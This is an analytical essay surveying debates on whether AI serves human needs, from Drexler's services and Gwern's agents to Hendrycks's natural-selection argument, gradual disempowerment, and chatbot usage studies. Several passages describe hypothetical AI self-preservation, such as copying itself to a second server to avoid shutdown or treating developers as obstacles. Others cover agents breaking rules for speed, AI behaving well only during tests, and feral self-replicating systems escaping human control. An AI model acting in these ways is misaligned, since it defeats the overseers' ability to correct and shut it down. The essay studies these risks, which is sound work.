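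These premises lead to what he calls comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that could together do anything an AGI could, including developing new services on request. In a chapter entitled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", he concludes that neither military or economic competition nor the wish to improve people's lives requires a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. Services also have engineering advantages, because developers can test each part separately and use one system to look for mistakes in another's work.

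The claim is narrower than the chapter's title suggests. Drexler counts stable agents that stick to a task as services, so the program that books flights fits his model. He also concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that someone will probably build an AGI agent unless others prevent it, because so many people dream of doing so. His argument covers what buyers have reason to want, but developers sometimes build systems before buyers ask for them.

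In a later chapter, Drexler considers whether competition would force people to hand over their largest decisions to AI. He accepts that it will favour handing over fast decisions, such as when to launch a defensive missile or sell a share, but argues that in strategy quality matters more than speed. American planners, for example, have revised nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy itself allows for a very quick response. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one by instinct. Drexler therefore expects senior people to keep their authority.

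Decision-makers may well keep control in name. But if a chief executive cannot tell which of five plans is best and picks one by instinct, whoever or whatever wrote the list has most of the control. The argument that people will keep control also works better for chief executives, who like having authority and can defend it, than for a loan officer whose employer would be glad to save her salary.

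### Why customers might prefer agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen thinks agents will outcompete tools. People want to arrive without having to drive, rather than just get good advice about a route, so agents come closer to what customers want. Agents also save the time that people spend approving actions.

That saving grows as AI improves. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. Gwern gives the example of a stock-trading system in which a human overseer causes half the delay. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the system's speed, while a rival that removed the overseer would not have this limit.

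Sometimes the person also makes the results worse. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human errors, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help to prepare the openings. Chess has an agreed score, so everyone can see when the human player makes the team worse. It is much harder to show that a manager adds nothing to a decision about whom to promote, partly because people disagree about what a good decision would be.

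Gwern also doubts that tools are as safe as they look. Google Maps only gives directions, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic, and critics have accused it of making some areas worse. People who rely on directions also become less able to notice bad ones. In both cases a person formally takes the action, but their approval provides little protection.

He also argues, more ambitiously, that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it should be able to match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. He admits that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when to hold back. He cites trials that use early results to decide what to test next, which can often reach an answer with fewer subjects than trials with a fixed plan. Neural networks likewise improve when they can choose which parts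 of an input to focus on or which examples to learn from.

But most of these choices happen inside a calculation or during training, and a translation service could make them too. They don't show that a system becomes more intelligent when it can also send emails or spend money. Gwern's argument is more persuasive about scientific research, where a program that can run its own experiments will learn things it couldn't learn from existing data.

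In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that separate services could compete with a unified system for long. Writing his essay, for example, required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to divide that work between a service that understands and a service that writes. Different jobs also draw on many of the same mental abilities, so it may be cheaper to build those abilities into one system.

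Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete. Whatever combines them would need broad knowledge of the world and long-term plans, so it would resemble the agent that the services were supposed to replace. Firms would also have reason to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the owners may dismiss her and tell the system to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

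General models, which developers build once and adapt to many uses, have since borne out much of Ngo's doubt about specialised parts. Drexler's account fits better with how companies use these models. A business usually sets one up for a particular job, and its work ends when that job is done. This limit weakens as jobs get longer.

### Fifty approvals or one check

An invented example shows why sensible people might choose an agent. An office manager has a job with 50 steps. With a tool, he spends 2 minutes approving each step, or 100 minutes total. An agent does the whole job and he spends 10 minutes checking the result, but 5 percent of the time he misses a problem.

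The agent saves him 90 minutes, or 1.5 hours. If each failure costs him *L* hours, failures cost an average of 0.05 × *L* hours per job. He gains from the agent as long as

0.05 × *L* < 1.5

so he should use it unless a failure would cost him more than 30 hours. Few office mistakes are that expensive. A faster model would not rescue the tool, since 50 approvals take 100 minutes however quickly the model works.

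The example favors the tool because it assumes that his approvals catch every mistake. By the fortieth approval, he may be clicking "yes" without reading. If 3 percent of the jobs he approves step by step also fail, the agent is better as long as a failure wastes less than 75 hours.

Longer jobs strengthen the case for the agent, even though more can go wrong. With 500 steps, the approvals take almost 17 hours. If each step is as risky as before, the agent fails about 40 percent of the time, but the manager still saves time on average if he can start over or repair the damage within about 41 hours. This assumes that a 10-minute check works as well on the longer job.

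His third option is to approve only the steps that carry most of the risk, such as those that delete files or send money, and then check the result at the end. Suppose five of the 50 steps are this risky, and approving them and checking the result cuts the failure rate to 1 percent. The table shows his average time per job, in minutes, including the time he can expect to lose to failures.

| | Approve all 50 steps | Approve 5 risky steps | Check only at the end |
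|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's time | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of failure | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Average cost if a failure costs 10 hours | 100 | 26 | 40 |
| Average cost if a failure costs 50 hours | 100 | 50 | 160 |
| Average cost if a failure costs 200 hours | 100 | 140 | 610 |

Requiring human approval at a few well-chosen steps is worthwhile even when the stakes are quite modest. This supports something like Drexler's division of labour, in which people make the most important decisions and AI handles the rest quickly. But this depends on knowing beforehand which five steps are risky.

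The calculation changes when other people bear the loss. Suppose the job involves customers' records, and a failure would take 200 hours of the customers' time in total but none of the manager's. He then has only his own working time to consider, which is 10 minutes with a single check, 20 with five approvals and 100 with fifty, so he chooses the single check. This saves him 90 minutes compared with the tool, while his customers lose an average of 10 hours per job. As with the scheduling assistant, the demand claim and the no-aims claim are both true, but here the benefit claim is false for everyone except the person who chose the software.

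### What the demand for agents is worth

AI companies have sold agents widely since 2025, particularly for writing software. Customers could have kept using chatbots and carried out each suggestion themselves, so their choice shows demand for autonomy, at least in the engineer's sense of acting without step-by-step approval. This counts against Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would mostly remain a tool, but much less against Drexler, who expected agents for bounded tasks. We also learn little from it about whether the people affected by these agents would have agreed to their use.

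The economic stakes could be large. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job, carry out research on their own, and make copies of themselves. The model calculates output, *Y*, as follows:

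Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *H*)^(1−α)

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*H* + ω*N*))^(1−α)

*K* stands for machines and buildings, *A* for the level of technology, *H* for human workers and *N* for agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and α, which is 0.35, measures how much output depends on capital. If there are as many agents as workers and each does the work of two people, the labour term triples and output roughly doubles, even if the agents invent nothing.

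Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. Annual growth averaged 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times larger, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raised that average. Twenty years of growth at the median rates, 2.0 and 4.6 percent, would make Agent World's economy only about 65 percent larger. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World did slightly worse than Tool World because there was too little computing power to run many agents or the agents were not much better than people.

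Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap follows from his assumptions. The size of the human population limits Tool World by design, while in Agent World he assumes that researchers have already made agents safe and that the economy adjusts without disruption. The results are therefore an upper bound on what agents might offer. He calculates that sticking with tools until 2045 would be worthwhile if it brought safety, stability or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk.

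The gap also doesn't show what would be lost by choosing Drexler's services over self-directed agents, because his services could automate research without a person at every step, which Tool World rules out. An economy can also be much larger without meeting more people's needs. If agents fully replace workers, which is the extreme case of the automation that worried Acemoglu and Restrepo, the extra income may go to whoever owns the agents.

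### Goals that serve other goals

Strong demand for agents is compatible with the no-aims claim as long as the agents pursue only what people ask of them. The main theoretical reason to doubt that they will is that they may also pursue instrumental goals, which are goals that help a system achieve some other goal. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a few instrumental goals would help with a very wide range of final goals, including staying in existence, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to own a yacht both need to be alive, and both could use more money.

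A machine could arrive at the goal of self-preservation by simple calculation. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a job and 0 for failing. It has a 90 percent chance of finishing, or 98 percent if it first copies itself to a second server in case someone switches off the first. If nothing else affects the score, the best plan is to make the copy, even though nobody gave the agent a survival instinct. This is a numerical version of the usual reply to Zador and LeCun. But if the agent loses 0.1 points for copying itself without being asked, its expected score with the copy is 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88, compared with 0.90 without it, so the best plan is not to make the copy.

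Bostrom also proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with any goal, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. People usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that such a machine could also have a small one. A program that translates a single sentence gains nothing from surviving until next year or acquiring more resources. He thinks instrumental goals are a danger in systems whose final goals have no limit in scope or time, and that essentially all practical tasks have such limits or could be given them. Developers could also train systems not to waste effort on anything outside the task.

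One of his own examples shows how hard it may be to set those limits. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that a program meant to play the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. A chess game ends, so limiting how long a task lasts is not enough. The developer must also limit what the program can use, and must think of every resource that matters. That seems manageable for an agent that books one flight with one credit card, but less so for one that spends six months running a construction project, where acquiring money, materials and cooperation is part of the job.

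### Does finishing long tasks require wanting?

Some people argued that language models had turned out not to want anything, and that those who had predicted dangerous agents should admit it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) that the models of the time showed little sign of wanting because they were bad at long tasks, and that they would show more as they got better at them.

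He defines wanting by behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. People might reasonably begin to describe a blender as having goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, though nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. Long projects in the real world run into surprises, so a system that completes one must keep returning to its target whatever gets in the way.

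Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that an AI's target need not be the one developers trained it to pursue or users requested. Early humans wanted good meals, warmth and admiring friends, and those desires tended to help them pass on their genes. Until humans invented birth control, an observer might have concluded that they wanted as many descendants as possible. Training might similarly give an AI a mix of targets that match its developers' intentions only while conditions stay the same. If the developers then tried to shut it down, it would treat them as another obstacle to those targets.

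The first claim is close to true by definition, as Soares says. A travel agent that gave up at the first cancelled flight would not be worth paying for, so customers who pay for long tasks are paying for persistence. But persistence during a task does not show where the agent's goal came from, or whether any of it remains after the task ends.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, pressed this point in the discussion below the essay. A system that is good at working out which action would lead to the most X may be just as good at doing so for Y. If so, the user can change what it "wants" by changing the question. Arguments about danger rely on a stronger kind of wanting, one that people cannot easily alter or test, and Christiano thought the argument switched between the two meanings of "want".

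Other readers offered counterexamples. A chess program makes good long-range plans but does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board. Companies can pursue an objective for decades even when few employees care about it for its own sake. Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can write a full plan in advance for a messy problem such as a series of biology experiments, because each result changes what to do next. A reader asked why one could not consult the system again after every result. That would work, but it would again require the fifty approvals, and the example of the office manager suggests that many users will let software submit the next question for them.

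When an AI agent pursues a goal persistently, the persistence may come from the program around the language model rather than from the model itself. The model may have no goal beyond answering the latest question, while the program keeps giving it the same goal and starts again after each setback. People can still replace a goal written in the program's instructions if they have access to the program and the agent has not taken steps to prevent them. A goal that training had built into the model would be much harder to find or remove.

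The two sides have struggled to agree on a test. One reader gave a 70 percent chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He also expected it could do this while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Others answered that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and one thought that developing a measure would take several scientific breakthroughs. Without one, sceptics and believers can keep disagreeing about whether a successful agent is just a tool or wants to succeed.

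Drexler returned to the question in a November 2025 essay, "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", which he revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* two months later. Like Zador and LeCun, he says the drive to survive comes from evolution, and he thinks this is why people wrongly imagine AI as a creature. Developers reward a model for doing its tasks well, not for surviving. He compares this to breeding farm animals to be useful and pleasing to people. Developers can also copy a model, stop it and start it again, so it needs no continuous self.

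Drexler accepts that AI can behave as if it had goals. Language models learn from the writing of people who value their lives and seek power, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. Training through long interaction with an environment, or a design that deliberately preserves a goal, could have a similar effect. Drexler thinks such behaviour depends on particular choices, so developers can change it, whereas a basic drive would be much harder to counter. He worries more that AI will become very good at giving people what they appear to want, in ways that damage their judgement and independence. That would undermine the claim that AI benefits people, but not the claim that it has no aims of its own.

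The philosopher Maarten Boudry draws a similar distinction in *What Does AI Want?* He argues that living things have lasting drives tied to a sense of self, while digital systems have narrow goals that depend on the context. A language model that nobody prompts, he writes, will sit idle forever. This is true of the model by itself, but a company can connect it to a program that gives it a new task every morning, and some of the most useful agents work roughly this way.

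Drexler also argues that the burden of proof favors him, because his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he need only show that some designs do not. This seems to misdescribe the danger, since a single capable system with a lasting aim might do great harm even if a thousand others were harmless. Drexler makes a good case that intelligence can come without lasting aims, but that alone does not make it likely that every developer will build it that way. A safe design protects people only if developers choose it, which depends on its cost and on the competition they face.

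The spread of agents does not favour either side of this disagreement, because both expected capable AI to finish long tasks. An agent that works all night to repair software is persistent in Soares's sense, but it also does what Drexler would expect of a service. Researchers could learn more by changing the agent's instructions halfway through and seeing whether it accepts them, or by giving it unrelated jobs and checking whether it pursues the same goal in all of them. Agents have sometimes gone beyond what people authorised, but that does not establish a lasting goal either, since breaking a rule may just be the quickest way to finish the requested job.

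## Whether competition can steer AI away from human needs

An AI agent that breaks a rule to finish a job faster may win customers from a slower agent that keeps the rule. If enough buyers choose by speed, agents that break rules will spread, even though no buyer asked for that. Several writers think this kind of selection, among AI systems and among the firms that use them, could determine how AI develops even if every system does what its user requested.

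### Drift and replicators

One version of the argument predates modern AI and doesn't depend on machines that think. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) proposed asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" He wanted to know whether a technological society has requirements that shape decisions no matter who holds power, as The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* recounts.

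Societies acquire such requirements gradually, a process Winner called "technological drift", according to The Society Pages. A hospital that moves its records onto computers, for example, soon needs backup power, security staff and a contract for updates, and after ten years nobody on the wards knows how to run it on paper. In an excerpt on the Mars Hill Audio website, Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. A school with software that marks multiple-choice tests may come to think of learning as whatever those tests measure. If this is common, AI could match human needs closely because those needs had changed to suit it.

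The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2015) went further in her answer to the Edge question about thinking machines. She has written widely on memes, pieces of culture such as tunes or recipes that spread as people copy them. She believes memes redesigned human brains, and that digital information is now doing the same to computers. People designed their phones and servers for their own purposes, but in her view selection among pieces of copied information really drives their development. She compares humanity's future to what happened to mitochondria, once independent cells that larger cells absorbed and now use as a power supply. She expects people to give up their independence because they want what the machines offer "far too much".

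Both cells gained from that merger, as Blackmore says, so her comparison doesn't show that people would lose. And videos spread mostly because people want to watch them. Even if information spreads by selection, we need an argument about which traits will spread before we can conclude that AI will work against people.

### Three conditions for natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, begins his argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) with three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin, none of which requires genes.

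1. Variation: individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many kinds of AI agent, because an army, a bank and a household want different things and because varied groups of systems tend to make fewer mistakes than a single one.
2. Retention: each generation resembles the one before. Developers adapt existing models, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse methods and data that worked.
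3. Differences in success: some variants spread more than others. Companies copy products that sell and drop those that don't.

Web browsers meet all three conditions. Google's Chrome gained users by adding features they liked, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer became slow and unreliable, and Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the technology behind Chrome. Competition selected for usefulness here, so someone who believes that AI develops to meet human needs could use the same example.

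Hendrycks thinks harmful traits will spread as well. When users can't check an answer, a system that only appears useful will sell as well as one that is. A system that runs a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than one the company can do without, so it will last longer. An agent with more money and access can do more for its owner. Weaker rules also leave an agent more options. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" will do better than one told "don't break the law" whenever it can profit from an offence that nobody notices.

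He calls these traits selfish, meaning that they help a system's own information to spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. By this definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless has behaved selfishly. The definition presumably also covers older machines such as the power loom. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish AI will spread, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds.

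Animals often help each other, and Hendrycks considers whether AI systems might help people for the same reasons. One reason is that the other animal may return the favour, but he expects people to have little to offer once AI is better at everything. Another is kinship, but that would lead AI systems to favour each other. He also doubts that careful developers can solve the problem alone, since less careful ones will build agents that outcompete theirs.

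Some arithmetic shows what this argument needs. Suppose a tenth of the agents in use have the loose rule about the law and the rest have the strict one. The loose agents earn slightly more, so in each round firms make 1.1 copies of each loose agent and one copy of each strict agent. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which in a simple case like this gives the change in the loose agents' share as

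change in share = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for a loose agent and 0 for a strict one, *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves, and *w̄* is its average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if loose agents leave more copies than strict ones. The covariance is 0.009 and *w̄* is 1.01, so the share of loose agents rises by about 0.9 percentage points in the first round. After 24 rounds, most agents are loose.

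Suppose people also discover and withdraw some of the loose agents in each round. If they withdraw 5 percent, each loose agent leaves 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 copies on average, and loose agents still spread. If they withdraw 15 percent, the figure is 0.935 and loose agents die out. The threshold is about 9 percent. Lewontin's conditions hold both above and below it, so they aren't enough to predict whether AI will become more or less law-abiding, which depends on what people notice and what they do about it.

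Hendrycks's main evidence that people will do too little is the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. Developers then moved to neural networks, which perform far better but which nobody fully understands. This history shows that developers will give up one safety property for better performance, but it is weaker evidence that customers will keep buying systems that hurt them.

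### Dogs and their breeders

The best-known reply starts from dog breeding, which meets the same three conditions. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich pointed out that many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. They think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors.

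Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is thoroughly domesticated by this test, because people decide which models to develop, release and discard. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through competition among models in the wild. Even an AI that redesigned itself would choose its changes with foresight, so its evolution would not be blind either.

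They add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill while keeping full control of which systems it copied. Domestication serves the people who do the selecting, which again raises the question of whose needs count.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that people in charge of AI often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so it makes little difference that a person formally made the choice. Boudry and Friederich point in response to the history of aviation. Airlines competed fiercely, yet flying became much safer, because passengers wanted to survive and because regulators and courts punished carelessness. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, legal settlements over the airline's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy. They say nuclear power also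 became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

These cases show that competition can favour safety, but aviation had an unusual advantage. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers and quickly becomes public. AI can do damage that appears slowly or falls on someone else, like the office manager's customers, who lost hours so that he could save minutes. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to list in advance what could go wrong, and its engineers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. They reply to the second point that breeders, despite occasionally producing a poisonous potato, managed for centuries without knowing any genetics.

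Dog breeders could see when a dog bit someone, but an AI that knew how people were judging it might behave well only during tests. People would then see no bad behavior to select against. Boudry and Friederich say that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had them, so this scenario can't explain how selection produced those motives. That is a fair criticism of the evolutionary argument, but Boudry and Friederich admit that the AI would be just as dangerous if its motives came from somewhere else.

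Their essay also mentions Darwin's "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and slowly change the breed without intending to. This may describe the AI market better than either deliberate breeding or natural selection. Firms could change AI in the same way by keeping whichever agents got the job done. Nobody would have planned the result, as Hendrycks says, but it would still depend on the firms' preferences, as Boudry and Friederich say. Harmful traits would spread if the firms didn't notice the harm, or if they noticed it but the harm fell on others.

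### How domestication could end

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI "went feral", people could end up facing systems with something like an animal's drive to survive. For this to happen, systems would have to copy themselves without human supervision, and the copies would have to differ and compete for computing time, money or other resources over many generations. Most computer viruses copy themselves but never vary, so they spread without evolving. If all these conditions held, systems that resisted removal would leave more copies.

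Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin (2015), in *Will Thinking Machines Think About Themselves?*, assume that machines will one day control their own electricity and internet bandwidth and be responsible for their own "life" and "death". The machines that survived would be those with a goal of becoming more efficient or productive. They would compete for resources, and those that formed alliances would do best, so they might develop something like a human sense of self. But because one machine can read another's contents directly, allied machines might come to share a collective self, more like a colony of ants. Tracy and Laurin see some hope in this, since a machine with a sense of self might feel empathy for people.

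Hendrycks and his critics disagree mostly about Tracy and Laurin's first assumption, that machines already control their own power supply and decide which of them survive. If that is the case, people have lost control, whatever the machines feel. Tracy and Laurin don't say how this would come about, but it would probably happen gradually. A company might first let its agents start other agents, then let them pay for computing automatically, and then stop checking the bills. People could still shut everything down, but most agents would be running without anyone having decided that they should.

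Some biologists and AI researchers think the danger is close. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria for success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where the criteria emerge without them. Tierra, an early example of an ecosystem, was a sealed-off digital world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and Quillette published a version of that reply as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

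Müller and his co-authors disagree with Boudry about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programming agents, has a language model write a new version of one, and tests the result. They see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry considers it breeding, because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents are developed further. He seems right about this system, though it would take only a small change to select agents by something else, such as how much money they earn online.

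Müller and his co-authors also argue that farmers select animals for traits that don't make them harder to control, such as the taste of their milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait on which human control depends. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, so this is weak evidence that people could control an agent with an email account and a budget.

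They also object that when anyone can download and modify a model, later users may select for addictiveness or skill at evading filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, by people with bad intentions, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. This works as an answer about natural selection. But the comparison also implies that a product can kill many of its customers even when people control it completely and spend decades improving it to match what customers buy.

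Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He agrees with his opponents that any incomplete attempt to wipe it out would favour the copies hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders. That seems plausible if feral systems improve slowly enough for defenders to respond.

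### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could also lose influence even if no AI ever sought power and every system stayed under someone's control. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, shop and protest, but also because these institutions can't work without them. Firms need workers and customers, armies need soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. If AI can do all this more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

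A government's budget shows how this could happen. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year in tax, $70 billion from workers and $30 billion from companies. If spending $1 billion on schools eventually brings in an extra $1.2 billion in tax because educated workers earn more, even a finance minister who doesn't care about children would fund the schools.

AI then takes over most of the work. Revenue rises to $150 billion, but only $15 billion comes from workers. If the return on schooling falls in proportion to the revenue from workers, spending the same $1 billion on schooling brings in about $0.26 billion. A power station for data centres might bring in $1.5 billion, so the minister builds that instead. The figures are made up, but the same reasoning applies to roads, clinics and anything else that pays for itself by making people productive.

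Citizens also lose some of their bargaining power. A general strike that would once have threatened 70 percent of the government's revenue now threatens 10 percent. A few AI companies pay nearly all the rest, so the minister listens when they threaten to leave. If machines do most of the policing and fighting, the government no longer has to worry that its soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

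The government in this example is richer than before and could easily afford better schools. Citizens can still vote for that spending, and politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this protection could weaken too, because companies that profit from replacing people can use their money to influence policy and public opinion. People might then be unable to protect their incomes through politics, because their political influence had depended on those incomes.

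Existing governments offer some evidence on both sides. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and still serves its citizens well, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it needs its people to run everything else. Many autocratic oil states, whose rulers have less need of income tax, give citizens little say. This suggests that voting can do much to keep a state serving its people even when it doesn't need their money, at least where they won their rights before the state had another source of income. No country has yet tested whether those rights would last if the state needed neither their money nor their work.

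In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that companies today mostly do what benefits their shareholders. If AI ran the companies, shareholders would presumably still receive most of the surplus and could spend it on whatever they liked. The reader thought something else would have to go wrong for people with plenty of capital to lose out too. This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it doesn't apply to people who own no shares. They would benefit only if someone gave them shares or taxed the companies on their behalf, and they would need enough political influence to make that happen.

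*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even the gradual ways people could lose power depend on AI being misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its users or developers didn't intend. It also argues that AI that deliberately seeks power is a much greater worry. It does agree with the paper it responds to on one point about culture. Customs that left people unable to support themselves tended to disappear along with those people, and this limit would no longer apply once machines did the work.

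The argument about misalignment depends partly on what the word means. In the budget example, every AI could do exactly what its owner wanted, with the companies' systems maximising profits and the ministry's maximising revenue, and the schools would still decline. It is less clear why citizens would allow this if each had an equally capable AI adviser to warn them. They might still lack the means to stop it, but understanding the problem would improve their chances.

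*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. War, shortages or political resistance could slow AI down. A temporary interruption would only delay the problem, but it might allow time to secure rights and shares while institutions still need people.

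### Signs of selection against people

Useful products and entrenched ones can both sell well, so rising sales would not show which kind of selection is at work. Comparing agents that perform equally well but differ in how easily a company can replace them would reveal more. If companies kept the hard-to-replace agents even after better ones became available, that would support Hendrycks's argument. Companies could also switch an agent off for one day a year to learn whether they can still manage without it.

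Researchers could also study how buyers respond to accidents. If buyers abandoned systems that harmed them but kept those that harmed other people, the market would be selecting for buyers' interests at everyone else's expense. If they abandoned both, perhaps because courts made them pay damages, AI would be developing as aviation did. The arithmetic about loose agents gives a rough test. A harmful trait will become rarer only if people withdraw the systems that have it fast enough to cancel out its commercial advantage.

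If an AI's copies changed over generations and became harder to remove, although nobody had designed them to, that would be evidence of undirected selection. A single AI copying itself onto a stranger's computer would be alarming, but it would not amount to evolution.

As AI companies pay a larger share of tax, researchers could track whether public spending follows votes or revenue, comparing countries with similar elections but different sources of revenue. They could also track how often a majority that wants a harmful AI system shut down succeeds. They would have to start soon. Even now a majority can't reliably close a particular data centre, so without a record of how much influence people have today, it would be hard to tell whether AI had reduced it.

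## What people use AI for and who pays for its development

Records of what people ask AI to do and who spends money on it are directly relevant to whether demand steers its development. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published large studies of chatbot use. Anthropic also disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public.

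### What people ask ChatGPT

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages to the chatbot by topic. Software did the sorting to protect users' privacy. The team came from OpenAI, apart from a few academics such as the Harvard economist David Deming. OpenAI says the sample was 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans, so it leaves out accounts that employers buy for their staff.

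Nearly 80 percent of use fell into three categories. Practical guidance, the most common, covers tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas, according to Gizmodo. Seeking information means using AI instead of a web search. Writing, the main use at work, includes drafting emails, editing and translating. Programming and self-expression each made up a fairly small share.

Use of ChatGPT outside work rose from 53 percent of the total in 2024 to 73 percent in 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's blog post on the paper. Use at work also grew, but more slowly. Most of the shift came from existing users changing what they asked for, and much less from new users with different habits.

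Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people in very different jobs use ChatGPT for much the same things. Teachers use it most for documenting and recording information, and salespeople for making decisions and solving problems. Krier expected demand to produce many specialised products, but these users put one general product to the same few uses in every profession. His prediction may hold better for the business customers the study left out.

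People can value a product highly without paying much for it. In 2025, the economists Collis and Brynjolfsson used choice experiments to estimate that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to Americans in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. OpenAI's annualised worldwide revenue that year was about $6 billion, according to Sherwood News. If the estimate is even roughly right, the claim that AI benefits people has some support, but developers collect only a small part of the benefit and so have a weak reason to increase the rest. The estimate also assumes that people know what a chatbot is worth to them, but someone who uses one purely out of habit would also want a lot of money to give it up.

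### Recipes at six, tax in April

Anthropic studies how people use Claude in its Economic Index reports. In January, Anthropic (2026) began to label conversations as work, personal use or coursework by asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts. The March edition covered one million conversations, of which 35 percent were about coding, according to The Decoder. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent, and work barely changed, from 46 to 45 percent. Anthropic (2026) attributed some of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays, and noted that many new sign-ups had brought in more casual users.

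For the newest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from every day instead of a single week and also classified what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common output at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. Code and other technical work made up only about a sixth, partly because these figures exclude Claude Code, the agent that many programmers now use instead of the chatbot. About 35 percent of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. This is close to the February figure, although the June report covers a slightly different set of products.

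The daily samples also show when people ask for different kinds of help. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Requests for advice about sleep peak at around 5 a.m. Users chose these times themselves, which supports Arikha's view that people turn to machines for ordinary needs as they arise.

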